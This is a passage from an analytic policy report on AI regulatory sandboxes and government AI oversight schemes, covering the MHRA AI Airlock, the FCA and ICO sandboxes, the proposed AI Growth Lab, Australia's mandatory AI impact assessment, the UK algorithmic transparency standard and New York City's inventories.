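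The MHRA has some protection against this. Members of its oversight groups sign confidentiality agreements and declare their interests, and one stakeholder described the expert committee and the Airlock team as a "firewall". The Airlock can't approve products, so companies don't get a certificate for taking part. The MHRA also published several unflattering results, including the finding that 20% of TORTUS notes may still have gone beyond their purpose. But in the pilot, at least, developers ran most of the tests on data the MHRA had not seen. Letting an independent laboratory repeat one or two tests on new data would provide a better check than another round of interviews.

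### Rules, drafts and recommendations

By December 2026, the Airlock's findings had reached official advice much more clearly than they had reached binding rules.

| Measure | Status | Connection with the Airlock |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on monitoring devices after sale | In force since June 2025 | Drafted before the pilot produced results |
| Planned-change rules in the draft 2026 regulations | Proposed to take effect in June 2027 | Cover the same problem as phase 2, but the draft came out before its report |
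| AI guidance proposed in the phase 2 report | Recommended | Based directly on the cases |
| National Commission's proposals | Advice to the government | The MHRA shared Airlock findings with the Commission |

The monitoring rules require manufacturers to watch more systematically for problems after a device goes on sale. MHRA's *2025 in MedTech* (2025) states that they have submitted more reports since the rules took effect. The pilot's workshop started from the incoming rules, so the Airlock tested how the rules might apply to AI but did not produce them.

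The MHRA published the draft Medical Devices (Amendment) Regulations 2026 on 8 May. The draft would let makers use a change control plan for software. Changes within an accepted plan would not need full recertification, according to Latham & Watkins' *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations*. Hill Dickinson's *Update to the medical devices regulatory regime* says the plans would be optional. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, the regulations are proposed for adoption in December 2026 and expected to take effect in June 2027, with transition periods of three years for most devices and five for diagnostic tests on samples such as blood or tissue.

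These plans would apply only to devices that an Approved Body oversees, which excludes Class I devices and general diagnostic tests, including PANProfiler. The makers of these excluded products don't face repeated outside assessments, and the new rules would add no outside check on their updates.

The Airlock probably deserves limited credit for the draft. *Chapter 10* (2022) records that the MHRA had by then already consulted on changing the rules for medical software, and regulators abroad were developing change control plans too. The draft also appeared a month before the phase 2 report, when some developers were still analysing their results. Officials may well have used what they heard in the workshops, but the published documents don't link any clause to a particular case.

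The pilot ended with 40 recommendations and phase 2 with 31. Many were for the MHRA to issue guidance on topics such as human oversight, significant changes and the performance of AI diagnostic tools. The MHRA's phase 2 report names no finished guidance from the pilot. It lists turning findings into guidance and policy as a priority for phase 3.

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the MHRA set up in September 2025, has a wider task than the sandbox. It is an independent advisory body with no legal powers. Its call for evidence drew 761 responses, and 73% of respondents disagreed that the current rules were enough to ensure safety and performance, according to HTN's *National Commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). People who answer such a call often want change, so the percentage is a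 poor guide to wider opinion.

On 10 September 2026 the Commission recommended continuous monitoring of AI devices in real use, a way for the public to search for safety information about them, and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) quotes the head of Newton's Tree in support of continuous monitoring. Newton's Tree knows the subject well but also sells monitoring software. The monitoring recommendation fits the Airlock's findings, but the Commission also heard from more than 12,000 people and could have reached the same view without the Airlock.

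The Commission also proposed authorising new AI models in stages. A model would start under close supervision and get wider permission once it had proved safe and effective in practice. This goes further than the Airlock, whose real-world tests kept AI outputs away from treatment decisions. The MHRA would have to decide how many patients a model must help safely before moving up a stage, and which errors would send it back. The government has promised to respond formally to the recommendations. Separate amendments to the Health Bill would support a future licensing system for medical devices, according to Healthcare Today's *MHRA regulatory reform amendments tabled* (2026).

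## UK sandboxes for data protection, finance and joint advice

Other British regulators help firms with AI products outside medicine. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, gives legal advice on real projects. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat their customers, helps firms test AI on those customers and lends computing power to firms still developing it. For a year, the ICO and FCA also answered firms' questions jointly with two other regulators. All these schemes work within existing law, as the AI Airlock does, but the government wants to set up an AI Growth Lab that would relax the law during a test.

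| Scheme | What a firm gets | Real customers involved | Effect on legislation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICO sandbox | Advice from ICO staff on one project | Sometimes | None |
| FCA AI Live Testing | Help with testing a system that is nearly ready or already in use | Yes | None |
| FCA Supercharged Sandbox | Computing power, software and data | No | None |
| AI and Digital Hub | One informal answer from several regulators | No | None |
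| AI Growth Lab (proposed) | Permission to operate under changed rules for a limited time | Yes | Temporary, possibly permanent |

### Legal advice on a real project

The ICO opened its sandbox as a trial in 2019 and chose ten of 64 applicants. Participants pay no fee but must commit staff time. Each participant agrees a plan with the ICO, and they work through the legal problems together and finish with an exit report, which the ICO publishes.

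Participants in the ICO's sandbox have to obey data protection law throughout. The ICO offers some reassurance that an accidental breach during the sandbox will not immediately lead to enforcement. At the end, it can state that it has seen no sign that the project would break the law, based on what the firm told it. This is weaker than an approval, because the firm may have left something out or change the product later.

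Yoti, a London company, went through the process with software that estimates a person's age from a photograph of their face. Websites use it to keep children away from adult material, among other things. Yoti wanted to extend the software to children aged 6 to 12, which meant training it on photographs of children.

One legal issue was whether those photographs were special category data, the class of personal data with the strictest protection. Biometric data, which can include images of faces, belongs to this class only if an organisation uses it "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" someone. Yoti's software estimates a person's age from a photograph without matching the face to a name or to another photograph. The ICO's 2022 exit report accepted that this use fell outside the special category.

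Yoti therefore still needed a lawful basis for using the photographs and proper safeguards for the children, but not the extra legal justification that special category data requires. The stricter rules would apply if a website kept the same image to recognise a returning visitor, because it would then be identifying a person.

A competitor can read the exit report and apply its reasoning without joining the sandbox, which is probably the scheme's main benefit to non-participants. The report is not evidence that the software estimates ages accurately enough for a particular website.

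The case's effect on official policy is harder to show. The ICO's 2024 guidance on biometric data uses the same test, but the test comes from the legislation, so the ICO would have used it anyway. The ICO does have one advantage over the MHRA, which is that it can often settle a question by explaining how it reads existing law, while many of the Airlock's findings call for new guidance or legislation.

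### Testing with a bank's customers

The FCA opened its regulatory sandbox in 2016 for financial products of all kinds. A firm tests its product on a limited number of customers, with safeguards agreed with the regulator. The FCA can give the firm a restricted licence, explain how the rules apply or waive one of its own rules, but it cannot waive an Act of Parliament.

In its *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017), the FCA counted 146 applications to the first two groups. It accepted 50, and 41 of those went on to test. About 90% of the firms that finished testing in the first group were moving towards a wider launch, and at least 40% had received investment during or after their tests. The FCA had selected these firms from the applicants, so some would surely have launched and found investors without its help.

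Two newer schemes focus on AI. The FCA proposed AI Live Testing in April 2025 for firms whose systems were close to release. Each firm works out with the regulator how to test its system and monitor it in use, with technical help from Advai, one of the testing firms in Singapore's pilot. In December 2025 the FCA named participants including NatWest, Monzo and Santander. The Supercharged Sandbox, which the FCA runs with the chipmaker Nvidia, gives firms at an earlier stage computing power, software and data to try out ideas before any customer sees them.

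Suppose a bank builds an assistant for people who have fallen behind on their loans. In the computing sandbox, the bank can send the assistant thousands of invented questions and correct its errors at no risk to anyone. But the invented questions will probably be clearer than real ones. A worried customer may leave out the most important fact, or agree to a repayment plan without understanding it. The bank can learn how often that happens only by testing with real customers, who could lose money because of a bad answer.

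Live testing therefore needs rules for when to stop, unlike the computing sandbox. In this example, the bank might have staff check every repayment plan at first, and end the test if customers accept plans they cannot afford. It would also have to keep checking after the test, because some customers with unaffordable plans will not miss a payment until months later.

The FCA has said it does not plan special rules for AI and will rely on existing ones, such as the duty on firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. It is therefore more likely to use what it learns from live testing in guidance, or in how its supervisors question a bank, than in a new binding rule. People outside the FCA will find these uses hard to trace.

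### One answer from several regulators

The FCA would ask whether the bank's assistant gives regulated financial advice, and the ICO would ask whether the bank may use customers' messages to train it. A small firm can get a correct answer from each regulator and still find it hard to follow both.

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the FCA, the ICO, the Competition and Markets Authority and Ofcom, the communications regulator. According to the DRCF's *Press Releases*, the forum launched an informal advice service, the AI and Digital Hub, on 22 April 2024. The year-long pilot gave firms free advice on questions involving more than one regulator. The advice did not change any rules or approve any products.

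The Hub received 30 applications. Whittaker's *Cross-regulatory innovation support for AI* reports that the Hub gave full responses to nine organisations and partial help to eleven, and published eight anonymised case studies. If each organisation applied once, ten received neither a full response nor partial help.

The Hub received 30 applications in a year, which is not many compared with the roughly 40 that the AI Airlock received in two weeks. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Airlock offered months of support while the Hub only answered a question. Firms may not have heard of the service or realised that their problem involved a second regulator. Some may also have been reluctant to describe a doubtful product to four regulators at once, particularly for advice that would not bind any of them. The application figures aren't enough to tell which of these explanations apply.

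The government announced more than £2 million for the pilot in 2023. If the regulators spent £2 million, the cost was about £100,000 for each of the 20 organisations that got some help. That is expensive for informal advice, even allowing for the work of setting up a new service. The published case studies could lower the cost per firm helped, since other firms can use them free, but only if those firms find them and have similar problems.

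The DRCF published its insights on 10 October 2025, about six months after the pilot year ended. It appears to have replaced the Hub with a Thematic Innovation Hub, which is organised around subjects, starting with AI agents, rather than individual firms' questions. Low demand may have influenced that decision, but the DRCF has not officially cited the application figures as a reason. The new approach would suit a regulator that gets the same question from different firms, but it is less useful to a firm that has an unusual product and a launch date to meet.

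### Investment in sandbox firms

The best quantitative evidence that sandboxes help firms comes from the FCA's original scheme. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020) studied it in *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks. The FCA admitted firms in groups at different dates, so the researchers could compare how a firm's funding changed after it entered with how funding changed over the same period for firms that had not entered.

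Firms that entered the sandbox raised about 15% more capital over the following two years than the comparison firms. Their probability of raising any capital rose by about half. The effects were larger for small and young firms, which investors usually know least about. This is consistent with investors treating a place in the sandbox as a sign that a firm is serious and that its regulatory problems are manageable.

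Comparing changes in the two sets of firms gives much better evidence than counting participants that found investors, because it removes the effect of any lasting difference between the sets, such as a better-connected founder. It does not fully rule out that the FCA chose firms just as they were about to raise money anyway.

A 15% advantage can also arise without any increase in total investment, if investors move money from other firms to those in the sandbox. Suppose two similar firms would each have raised £1 million, but one enters the sandbox and investors move £70,000 to it from the other. The first firm then raises £1.07 million, 15% more than the second firm's £0.93 million, but the total is still £2 million.

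More importantly, investment is a measure of benefit to firms and their owners. Investors look for products that will make money, and some products do so by treating customers badly. A lending model that overcharges confused borrowers, for example, could attract plenty of capital. The 15% figure therefore doesn't show whether customers were safer, less safe or no different. To find out whether a sandbox protects the public, researchers would have to compare customers' complaints, losses and compensation at participating firms with those at similar firms outside it.

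### A sandbox that changes the rules

On 21 October 2025, the government proposed an AI Growth Lab that would let firms use AI products in the live market in ways that current law prevents. It relied heavily on evidence about firms in making the proposal. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) set out the plan and asked for comments in *AI Growth Lab* (2025).

DSIT's proposal and the government's July 2026 guidance for businesses, the UK Government's *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026), describe a process that would run roughly as follows:

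1. Parliament passes an Act that specifies which rules ministers may relax and which they may never touch.
2. Ministers create a sandbox for a particular use of AI through secondary legislation, which is law that ministers make under an Act and that Parliament can normally reject but not amend.
3. Firms apply, and each successful firm gets a licence with its own limits, safeguards and monitoring.
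4. The firms test their products on the market, and the supervisors can stop a test at any time.
5. If the evidence is good, ministers make the change permanent for everyone, again through secondary legislation.

As of December 2026, the Lab is still a proposal without such powers, and no firm can get an exemption through it. Ministers plan to create the powers in the Regulating for Growth Bill, which is on UK Parliament's list of planned bills. In July 2026 the UK Government's *Regulation Action Plan Progress Report* (2026) still described the bill as "upcoming". In September the government promised that the powers would be ready to use in 2027, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026).

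### What an advisory sandbox can't do

The strongest argument for the Lab is that advice doesn't help when the law clearly forbids a use of AI. DSIT gives the example of medical scans. Under the regulations on medical radiation, an identifiable, registered professional has to take responsibility for each exposure and for interpreting the result. AI can draft the report or point out an abnormality, but a hospital can't let it report alone, however accurate it becomes. The AI Airlock could measure the software's accuracy but couldn't show what happens when no radiologist checks the report, because leaving it unchecked would be illegal.

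A trial under modified rules could provide that evidence, but it would need many scans. For example, to show that the software makes a dangerous error in fewer than 1 in 10,000 scans, at the usual 95% confidence level, the trial would need about 30,000 scans even if the software made no such errors. Someone would also have to check whether the software had missed anything, by rereading the scans or following the patients for long enough, so the hospital might save very little of its radiologists' time during the trial.

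DSIT also argues that regulation is slowing the use of AI. In an earlier call for evidence, 60% of the businesses that replied said regulation was a barrier, though such calls tend to attract critics. The radiation rule is clearer evidence, because it plainly prevents a use of AI that may eventually be safe, and there are likely to be other cases like it.

In *AI Growth Labs could accelerate AI innovation and deployment*, the industry body techUK welcomed the plan as a way to help companies develop and deploy AI safely.

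DSIT's estimates of the likely benefits are much less convincing. It expects participating companies to receive 6.6 times more investment than they would have without a sandbox. For a firm that would otherwise have raised £1 million, that implies several million pounds more, compared with an extra £150,000 based on the estimate by Cornelli and colleagues. It would take a very good comparison group to show credibly that the sandbox caused the larger increase.

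The second figure, that sandboxes bring products to market 40% faster, comes from the FCA's innovation programme, which DSIT compares with the standard process for authorising firms. Faster authorisation helps, but a firm also has to build its product and find customers. DSIT presents the figure as evidence for sandboxes that modify legislation, but the FCA's sandbox can waive only the FCA's own rules. The figure therefore shows at most that firms benefit from close contact with a regulator, which an advisory scheme can also provide.

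### Which rules are off limits

DSIT said it intended to set "red lines" that would keep consumer protection, safety, fundamental rights, workers' protections and intellectual property outside the Lab's remit. Firms would also remain liable to customers under consumer law, contracts and negligence law.

The list of red lines is hard to apply to DSIT's own example, the radiology trial. The rule that a professional must interpret a scan is a safety provision, so if every safety provision is a red line, the Lab can't run the trial. If the red line protects only the level of safety that patients get, the trial can go ahead, but somebody must first judge whether patients will be as safe under the new arrangement, which is what the trial is supposed to find out. The Act could address this by naming individual rules instead of broad categories, and by limiting how much risk a test may add.

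Intellectual property has drawn particular attention because AI companies want to train models on other people's work. In May 2026 an MP asked whether the bill would protect it. Blair McDougall, a business minister, answered that the government did not intend the powers to apply to intellectual property and that existing protections would stay in place, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This is a clear commitment from the current government, but only an exclusion in the Act would prevent a later minister from taking a different view.

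### From a trial to a permanent change

Ministers want to make successful rule changes permanent without a new Act each time. Otherwise, if a trial ends well but the old rule returns, a firm has to withdraw a working product while it waits for Parliament, and other firms can't offer it at all.

The bill would reduce scrutiny by letting ministers amend Acts of Parliament through secondary legislation. This is called a Henry VIII power, after a king who ruled partly by proclamation. Long Finance's *The Regulating For Growth Bill* describes this one as potentially "the mother of all Henry VIII powers", and its author hopes that it is. The power appeals to people who want faster reform, but it also worries people concerned about unchecked ministers.

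The government insists that the bill is not a deregulation measure. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries' *King's Speech 2026 briefing* (2026) quotes an assurance that it will not weaken consumer protection, workers' rights or regulators' independence. But according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the bill would strengthen regulators' duty to consider economic growth and give ministers more power over how they do so. A regulator with that duty may find it harder to recommend ending a popular trial. Ministers who had created a sandbox to promote growth would then decide whether it had worked. Publishing the measures of success before each trial, including how much harm would count as failure, would make that decision easier to check.

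A successful trial may also be a poor guide to how a permanent rule will work. Participants will be selected firms whose supervisors can stop them at any moment, whereas the permanent rule will cover every firm, including careless ones, with ordinary enforcement. Five well-run hospitals, for example, might use autonomous scan-reading software safely because they monitor it every day. If ministers then drop the requirement for a human reader without requiring daily monitoring, they will be introducing an arrangement that the trial did not test.

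### Other objections

The Royal Statistical Society's *What the AI Growth Lab gets right* supports the Lab but argues that it would not address the most important obstacles to using AI, which are a lack of skills, data that aren't ready for use, and the difficulty of matching data to what AI can do. For example, a company with customer records in three incompatible systems would gain nothing from an exemption from regulation. These obstacles are a good reason not to expect the Lab to transform the economy, but they don't justify keeping rules that no longer make sense.

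In a House of Lords debate on 26 March 2026, the Conservative peer Lord Holmes praised the idea but objected to dealing with AI one bill at a time. He wanted a single AI bill for all sectors, according to the record republished by Parallel Parliament (2026). A single bill could set general duties along with the exemptions, but it would take longer to agree, and the government has chosen the narrower approach.

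Ministers also have to decide who would run the Lab. DSIT described two options: a central body that works with regulators, or a lead regulator for each sandbox. A central body would suit a product such as an AI agent that books travel, moves money and handles medical records, because no single regulator covers all three. A lead regulator would know its own field better, which seems more valuable for the radiology trial than a single point of entry.

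In October 2026, John Kingman, a former Treasury official, and Shriti Vadera, a former minister, proposed a central UK Innovation Office in *Taming Leviathan*. It would have its own legal powers to oversee trials under modified rules and carry through the reforms that follow. They argue that many existing regulators struggle with new kinds of business. A separate office might well move faster, but it would depend on those same regulators for much of its knowledge of what can go wrong.

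DSIT promised to publish a summary of the responses to its call for evidence, which closed on 7 January 2026. In June an MP asked whether it planned to publish a response. The minister Kanishka Narayan replied that the findings would inform further policy, according to Parallel Parliament.

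## Trials inside government that became mandatory or lapsed

Most of the British sandboxes deal with products that companies want to sell, but governments also have to control the AI their own staff use, as Canada does with its risk-scoring questionnaire. An Australian pilot led to a binding rule for government agencies in little over a year. A British standard for publishing details of algorithms also became mandatory, but departments were slow to comply. A New York City task force finished its work without a list of the systems it was supposed to study. The outcome of an assessment designed for the National Health Service (NHS) is unclear.

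### Australia's three-month pilot

The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) advises the Australian government on its use of technology. From September to November 2024, staff at 21 volunteer agencies tested the DTA's draft impact assessment on their own uses of AI.

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Findings and recommendations* describes a form with 11 sections. In the first three, an official explains what the AI is for and rates its main risks. If every risk is low, the assessment ends once a senior executive endorses it. If any risk is medium or high, the official goes on to the other eight sections, which cover matters such as fairness, privacy, testing and how people can challenge a decision. These sections also call for a legal review and an internal governance review.

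Agencies reported 43 assessments, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Context, data and rationale*. Of these, 22 ended after section 3 and 14 went further, and the agencies didn't specify the type of the other seven. Officials rated only two uses of AI as high-risk. Ten agencies assessed one use each and one assessed none, while two agencies supplied 13 assessments between them. (The figures by agency add up to 42, one short of the total.)

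Agencies finished none of the 14 full assessments, and none got through legal review. The DTA extended the pilot from two months to three, but agencies' lawyers usually need at least several weeks to give advice, and some agencies would have had to buy outside advice. Feedback on the legal review therefore came mainly from people who had read the form without completing it. The pilot tested the short assessment for low-risk systems reasonably well but tested the full assessment poorly.

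Sixteen agencies returned 23 survey responses. The DTA published the answers to the yes-or-no questions as percentages of 23, but the percentages match a total of 22. This explains why it gives both 65% and 68% for the first question below, since 15 is 65% of 23 and 68% of 22. The table converts the percentages into counts out of 22.

| Question | Yes | No | Not applicable or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
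| Did the assessment identify risks that existing processes would have missed? | 15 | 7 | 0 |
| Did it help to manage such risks? | 11 | 9 | 2 |
| Did officials need specialist advice to complete it? | 12 | 6 | 4 |
| Did it lead to changes in the project? | 9 | 11 | 2 |

The nine changed projects are the best sign that the assessment did more than create paperwork, although the counts don't show how large the changes were. Most of the uses were still at an exploratory stage, when plans are easy to change.

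In 20 of the 23 responses, officials said they had filled in the form within five working days. About half of the assessments involved fewer than five people, but one took more than 20 working days and involved over 20 officials. Nearly half of the respondents did not say how long the whole process took, including approvals. The pilot therefore produced a usable estimate of the time and staff needed for a short assessment, but not for a full one.

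### Ratings that depended on the assessor

The risk rating in section 3 drew more comments than any other part of the form, and 43% of survey responses named it as a challenge. The questions were open-ended and covered indirect effects, such as damage to an agency's reputation. According to the Digital Transformation Agency, less experienced officials tended to underrate risks or overlook them.

Officials using the draft were also told to rate each risk as it would stand with their planned safeguards in place. If an agency wanted a chatbot to answer questions about benefits, an official who expected staff to check every answer could rate the risk of wrong advice as low. The assessment would then end at section 3, before anyone had asked whether the staff had time to check. Canada's questionnaire allows only a small deduction for safeguards.

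This makes the shortage of risky cases hard to interpret. The agencies may have had very few, or they may have kept difficult projects out of a voluntary exercise with a short deadline. The DTA accepts that officials may also have rated some risky uses as low-risk because they didn't know enough about AI.

Some agencies that already had thorough review processes also found parts of the form repetitive, although even they said it had identified risks that their own processes missed. Others thought its scope was too broad, because it covered any AI that would "materially influence" decision-making, which could mean most of what a government does. Agencies got approval fairly easily from their chief information officers, but executives who ran the policy or service concerned needed more briefing and time.

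### The Australian rule

The DTA released its report on the pilot on 17 November 2025, about a year after the pilot ended (Digital Transformation Agency, 2025). On 2 December, it announced that impact assessments would become mandatory (Digital Transformation Agency, 2025), and the revised policy took effect on 15 December. Outsiders had four weeks to read the findings before the rule took effect, although the draft form had been public since October 2024.

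In its guidance, the Digital Transformation Agency states that the pilot's findings shaped the final assessment. Several of the changes match particular complaints.

| Problem in the pilot | From December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Officials rated risks after allowing for planned safeguards | They rate the risk without safeguards first, and the remaining risk later |
| The form repeated some agencies' own processes | An agency may use its own process if it includes everything in the DTA's and gives the same or a higher risk rating |
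| Agencies could not complete the form early in a project | They start it at the design stage and finish it before deployment |
| Agencies feared the burden of assessing existing systems | They have until 30 April 2027 to deal with them |
| The title "assurance framework" was confusing | The DTA renamed it the AI impact assessment tool |

Separating the two risk ratings is the most useful change. In the chatbot example, the official would have to record a serious risk of wrong advice before accounting for the staff who are supposed to check the answers. The change won't help if the official overlooks the risk.

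The DTA refused to exempt existing systems, arguing that an exemption would be inconsistent with the government's commitment to build public trust. It had suggested giving agencies up to 18 months to review these systems, and the policy allows about 16 and a half. If an agency had 40 existing uses and each short assessment took three people two days, those assessments alone would take 240 person-days.

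The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA)'s *AI use case impact assessment* requires that a designated board or senior executive oversee each high-risk use and that the use be reviewed at least every 12 months. An agency that decides to deploy a high-risk use must also report it to the DTA. The DTA had concluded that the pilot did not provide strong evidence for a central body to oversee high-risk uses, since the pilot had produced only two. The reporting requirement is a modest compromise because it gives the DTA a record of high-risk systems without requiring its approval for each one.

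The policy binds most central government bodies, but not the defence portfolio or the intelligence agencies, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Implementation*. The first of its new duties took effect on 15 June 2026, and the rest follow in December (Digital Transformation Agency, 2026). Agencies have until 15 December 2026 to begin assessing their uses of AI, so it is too early to judge compliance.

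An older duty in the same policy gives some reason for doubt. Since February 2025, each agency has had to publish a statement about its use of AI. *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026), from the Australian research centre ADM+S, reports that many agencies had not made their statements easy to find or informative. Outsiders could at least look for those statements, but the new register of AI uses is internal to each agency, so they will have no comparable way to check whether it is complete.

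### Transparency records in the UK

The UK chose to make its government's algorithms public without rating their risks. In 2020, an algorithm that estimated exam grades during the pandemic favoured pupils at private schools. *Designing transparency for government AI*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, cites this as one of the controversies that led to the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS). The government published the standard in November 2021, piloted it in 2022 and revised it in response to feedback.

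A public body completes a template for each algorithmic tool and publishes the result on a central website. The Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* describes two tiers, a plain-language summary for the public and a detailed account for specialists. A record is easier to write than an impact assessment because the body doesn't have to decide whether the tool is safe or fair, but a tool with a clear record can still be unsafe or unfair.

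The standard was voluntary at first. In 2023 a member of the House of Lords asked about putting transparency duties into law, and the government replied that the standard was still evolving, according to Parallel Parliament. In February 2024 the government made the standard mandatory for central government through policy, not a new law.

The Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) describes a phased rollout that began in March 2024. Each organisation lists its algorithmic tools and publishes a record for those that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or deal directly with the public. The requirement also covers arm's-length bodies (public bodies outside the departments) if they provide public services or deal directly with the public.

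| Date | Published records |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | 7 |
| January 2025 | 33 |
| May 2025 | 59 |
| July 2025 | Over 70 |
| April 2026 | 125 |

Compliance was low at first. The National Audit Office, which examines government spending, found that only eight of 32 organisations said they always or usually complied with the standard, Computer Weekly reported.

A year later, the House of Commons committee that oversees public spending took up the problem. In the Committee of Public Accounts' *Use of AI in Government* (2025), published on 26 March, MPs criticised the slow progress and warned that it was putting public trust at risk. They also doubted whether DSIT, which runs the scheme, had enough leverage over the rest of government, and asked it for an update on compliance within six months. The inquiry's web page, UK Parliament's *Use of AI in Government* (2024), lists a follow-up letter from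 the department dated 18 November, nearly eight months after the report.

Public bodies added fewer than three records a month between March 2024 and January 2025, and about six a month from then until April 2026. The committee's report can't have caused all of this increase, because 26 of the new records appeared between January and early May 2025, and officials must have started writing many of them before the report came out. The inquiry was already under way, though, and may have put pressure on departments. The Government Digital Service, the part of DSIT responsible for the standard, also shortened the drafting process in May by revising the template.

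Ministers have not always had the latest count. In July 2025 one told Parliament that there were over 70 records, according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025). In November another put the number at "over 36", which was literally true but badly out of date (Parallel Parliament).

By the end of 2025, departments had met a target to publish records for every in-scope tool they had identified by March of that year. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* shows that this target excluded arm's-length bodies, which provide many public services. It also excluded any tool that a department had failed to identify by March or had started using later. A department with 20 tools in scope that identified 12 and published records for all 12 would have met the target while disclosing only 60% of those tools.

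The count is also a poor measure of how important the tools are. One record covers the supercomputer that produces the national weather forecast, and another covers software that helps inspectors choose which garages to visit by looking for signs of improper vehicle safety testing. The garage software could cause trouble for a particular business, so its record matters more to the people affected.

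In February 2026 an MP asked whether the government kept a register of its AI systems, and the minister pointed to the transparency standard (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026). The standard is a partial substitute at best, because it leaves out most internal tools, and such tools make up most of Canada's register.

The Government Digital Service analysed the published records in March 2026 to judge their effect on public understanding and trust. Reading the records can show whether they are clear and complete, but finding out whether they increase trust would require surveying people who had read them and comparing their answers with those of people who had not.

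### An assessment for access to NHS images

In 2022 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, designed a more demanding assessment for a national platform of medical images that the NHS was planning. Companies and researchers would be able to apply to use the images to develop AI. Applicants would first write down how their system might help or harm people, then discuss the project with patients and members of the public at a workshop and revise their answers. A committee would consider the assessment when deciding whether to grant access, and the NHS would publish the result.

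The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance* (2023), a survey of ways to assess AI risks, lists workshops among the methods of impact assessment, along with prompts, documents and discussion. In a workshop, a patient might point out that a scanning tool developed at large city hospitals could work badly on the older machines at a local clinic. Officials filling in a form by themselves could easily miss that.

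The design also made the assessment simple to enforce, because a team that skipped it would not get the images. Australian and Canadian departments control their own systems, so they could launch one without an assessment and run it until someone noticed. But the NHS could have enforced the assessment only on teams that needed its platform. A company with images from a private hospital or another country could have skipped it.

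It is unclear whether any team completed the assessment or whether the platform opened to developers. The design therefore provides no evidence on how long a workshop would have delayed a project or whether patients' comments would have changed it.

### New York City's missing list

New York City tried to write rules for its own automated systems before it had identified them. A 2018 law set up a temporary task force of officials and outside experts to recommend how the city should assess and explain automated decisions. The task force never tested a method on real systems, so it was not a pilot. Some members complained publicly that the city would not tell them which systems its agencies used, and the task force had no power to make agencies answer. Its November 2019 report made general recommendations and did not list the city's systems.

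Without seeing what agencies were using, the members could not sensibly settle even basic questions, such as what counts as an automated decision system. A definition that included every spreadsheet formula would overwhelm the city with assessments, but one limited to machine learning could leave out a simple points score that decides which families a social worker visits.

New York City later passed Local Law 35 of 2022, which requires agencies to report yearly on the algorithmic tools they use. A city spokesperson quoted by McDonough said the list published in March 2026 was the longest so far. The City Council reused the city code's definition of an algorithmic tool in its 2026 law on how such tools affect city employees. Local Law 35 is separate from the city's law on private employers' hiring software.

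In September 2026 the New York State Comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, published a follow-up to a 2023 audit that had found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to AI at New York City agencies. McDonough reports that the city still had no full inventory of its AI tools, no consistent citywide standards and no formal way for the public to raise concerns. It had made some progress, including definitions of AI, preliminary guidance on generative AI and a process for assessing risks. But agencies reported their own tools, and some of the risk assessments were voluntary.

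Self-reporting is a reasonable starting point, because the people who run a service know best what software it uses. The city could check their lists against its software contracts and interview staff at a few agencies each year. The contracts would reveal some tools an agency had forgotten or left out, but not those its own staff had built.

The city may soon have an office to do this. The Council passed laws in 2025 that require an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to analyse agencies' tools, evaluate their risks and handle complaints from the public. The office was due by June 2026. By early September, City Hall had budgeted for six positions but had announced nothing more about the office's work.

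### Authority, deadlines and cost

Authority over the agencies seems to matter most in whether a scheme lasts, though four cases can only suggest this, especially when the outcome of one is unknown. The DTA ran the Australian pilot and could write the results into the policy it also maintained. In the UK, public bodies had published only seven records by the time the standard became mandatory, and 125 about two years later. New York's task force could only ask for information and didn't get enough. The city then had to pass a law to obtain a yearly list.

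The importance of a deadline is less clear. The task force had a date for its report and still produced no inventory, while the DTA took a year to publish its findings and got a binding rule. The Australian pilot may have been helped by having a definite question to answer, since one of its stated aims was to gather evidence on whether to make the assessment mandatory. Deadlines may matter more once a rule exists, as British departments met theirs for publishing records of the tools they had identified.

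The small amount of work required probably also helped some schemes become mandatory, although the evidence is limited. Most Australian officials took no more than a week to complete the form, and a British record requires no judgment about risk. The NHS design would have required a workshop for each project, which is much harder to repeat across a whole government. But the Australian figures come mostly from low-risk systems, and the government made the full assessment mandatory before any agency had completed one in the pilot.

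Timing could also explain much of the difference. Australia and the UK made their schemes mandatory in 2024 and 2025, when departments were rapidly taking up generative AI and ministers wanted to reassure the public. New York's task force reported in 2019, when there was less pressure to act. Governments may also give authority, money and deadlines to schemes they have already decided to keep. If so, these are signs of political support more than causes of the schemes' survival.

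## What later laws took from the pilots

The agency that ran Australia's impact assessment trial also wrote the rule that made the assessment mandatory, so the link between the two was easy to follow. It is much harder to tell whether a legislature elsewhere learned from a trial, because lawmakers often reach similar designs on their own. Dates help somewhat, because a legislature can copy a scheme's design as soon as it is public but can't use the results until someone has collected them.

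New York City's hiring law is the best case to follow because researchers have documented its results thoroughly. The law requires a published yearly audit, but its coverage is narrow and the agency that enforces it mostly waits for complaints. Illinois, California and Colorado have since written their own rules on software in hiring, and none requires the audit. New Jersey legislators introduced a bill with a similar audit in December 2022, before New York City began enforcing its law, but the bill did not pass.

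### Illinois and California

Illinois amended its Human Rights Act, the state's general law against discrimination, in August 2024. Since 1 January 2026, an employer breaks that law if its use of AI in hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, or if it uses zip codes as a stand-in for one. Employers must also give notice that they use AI for these purposes. People who think an employer has discriminated can complain to the state's human rights agency and later sue the employer themselves.

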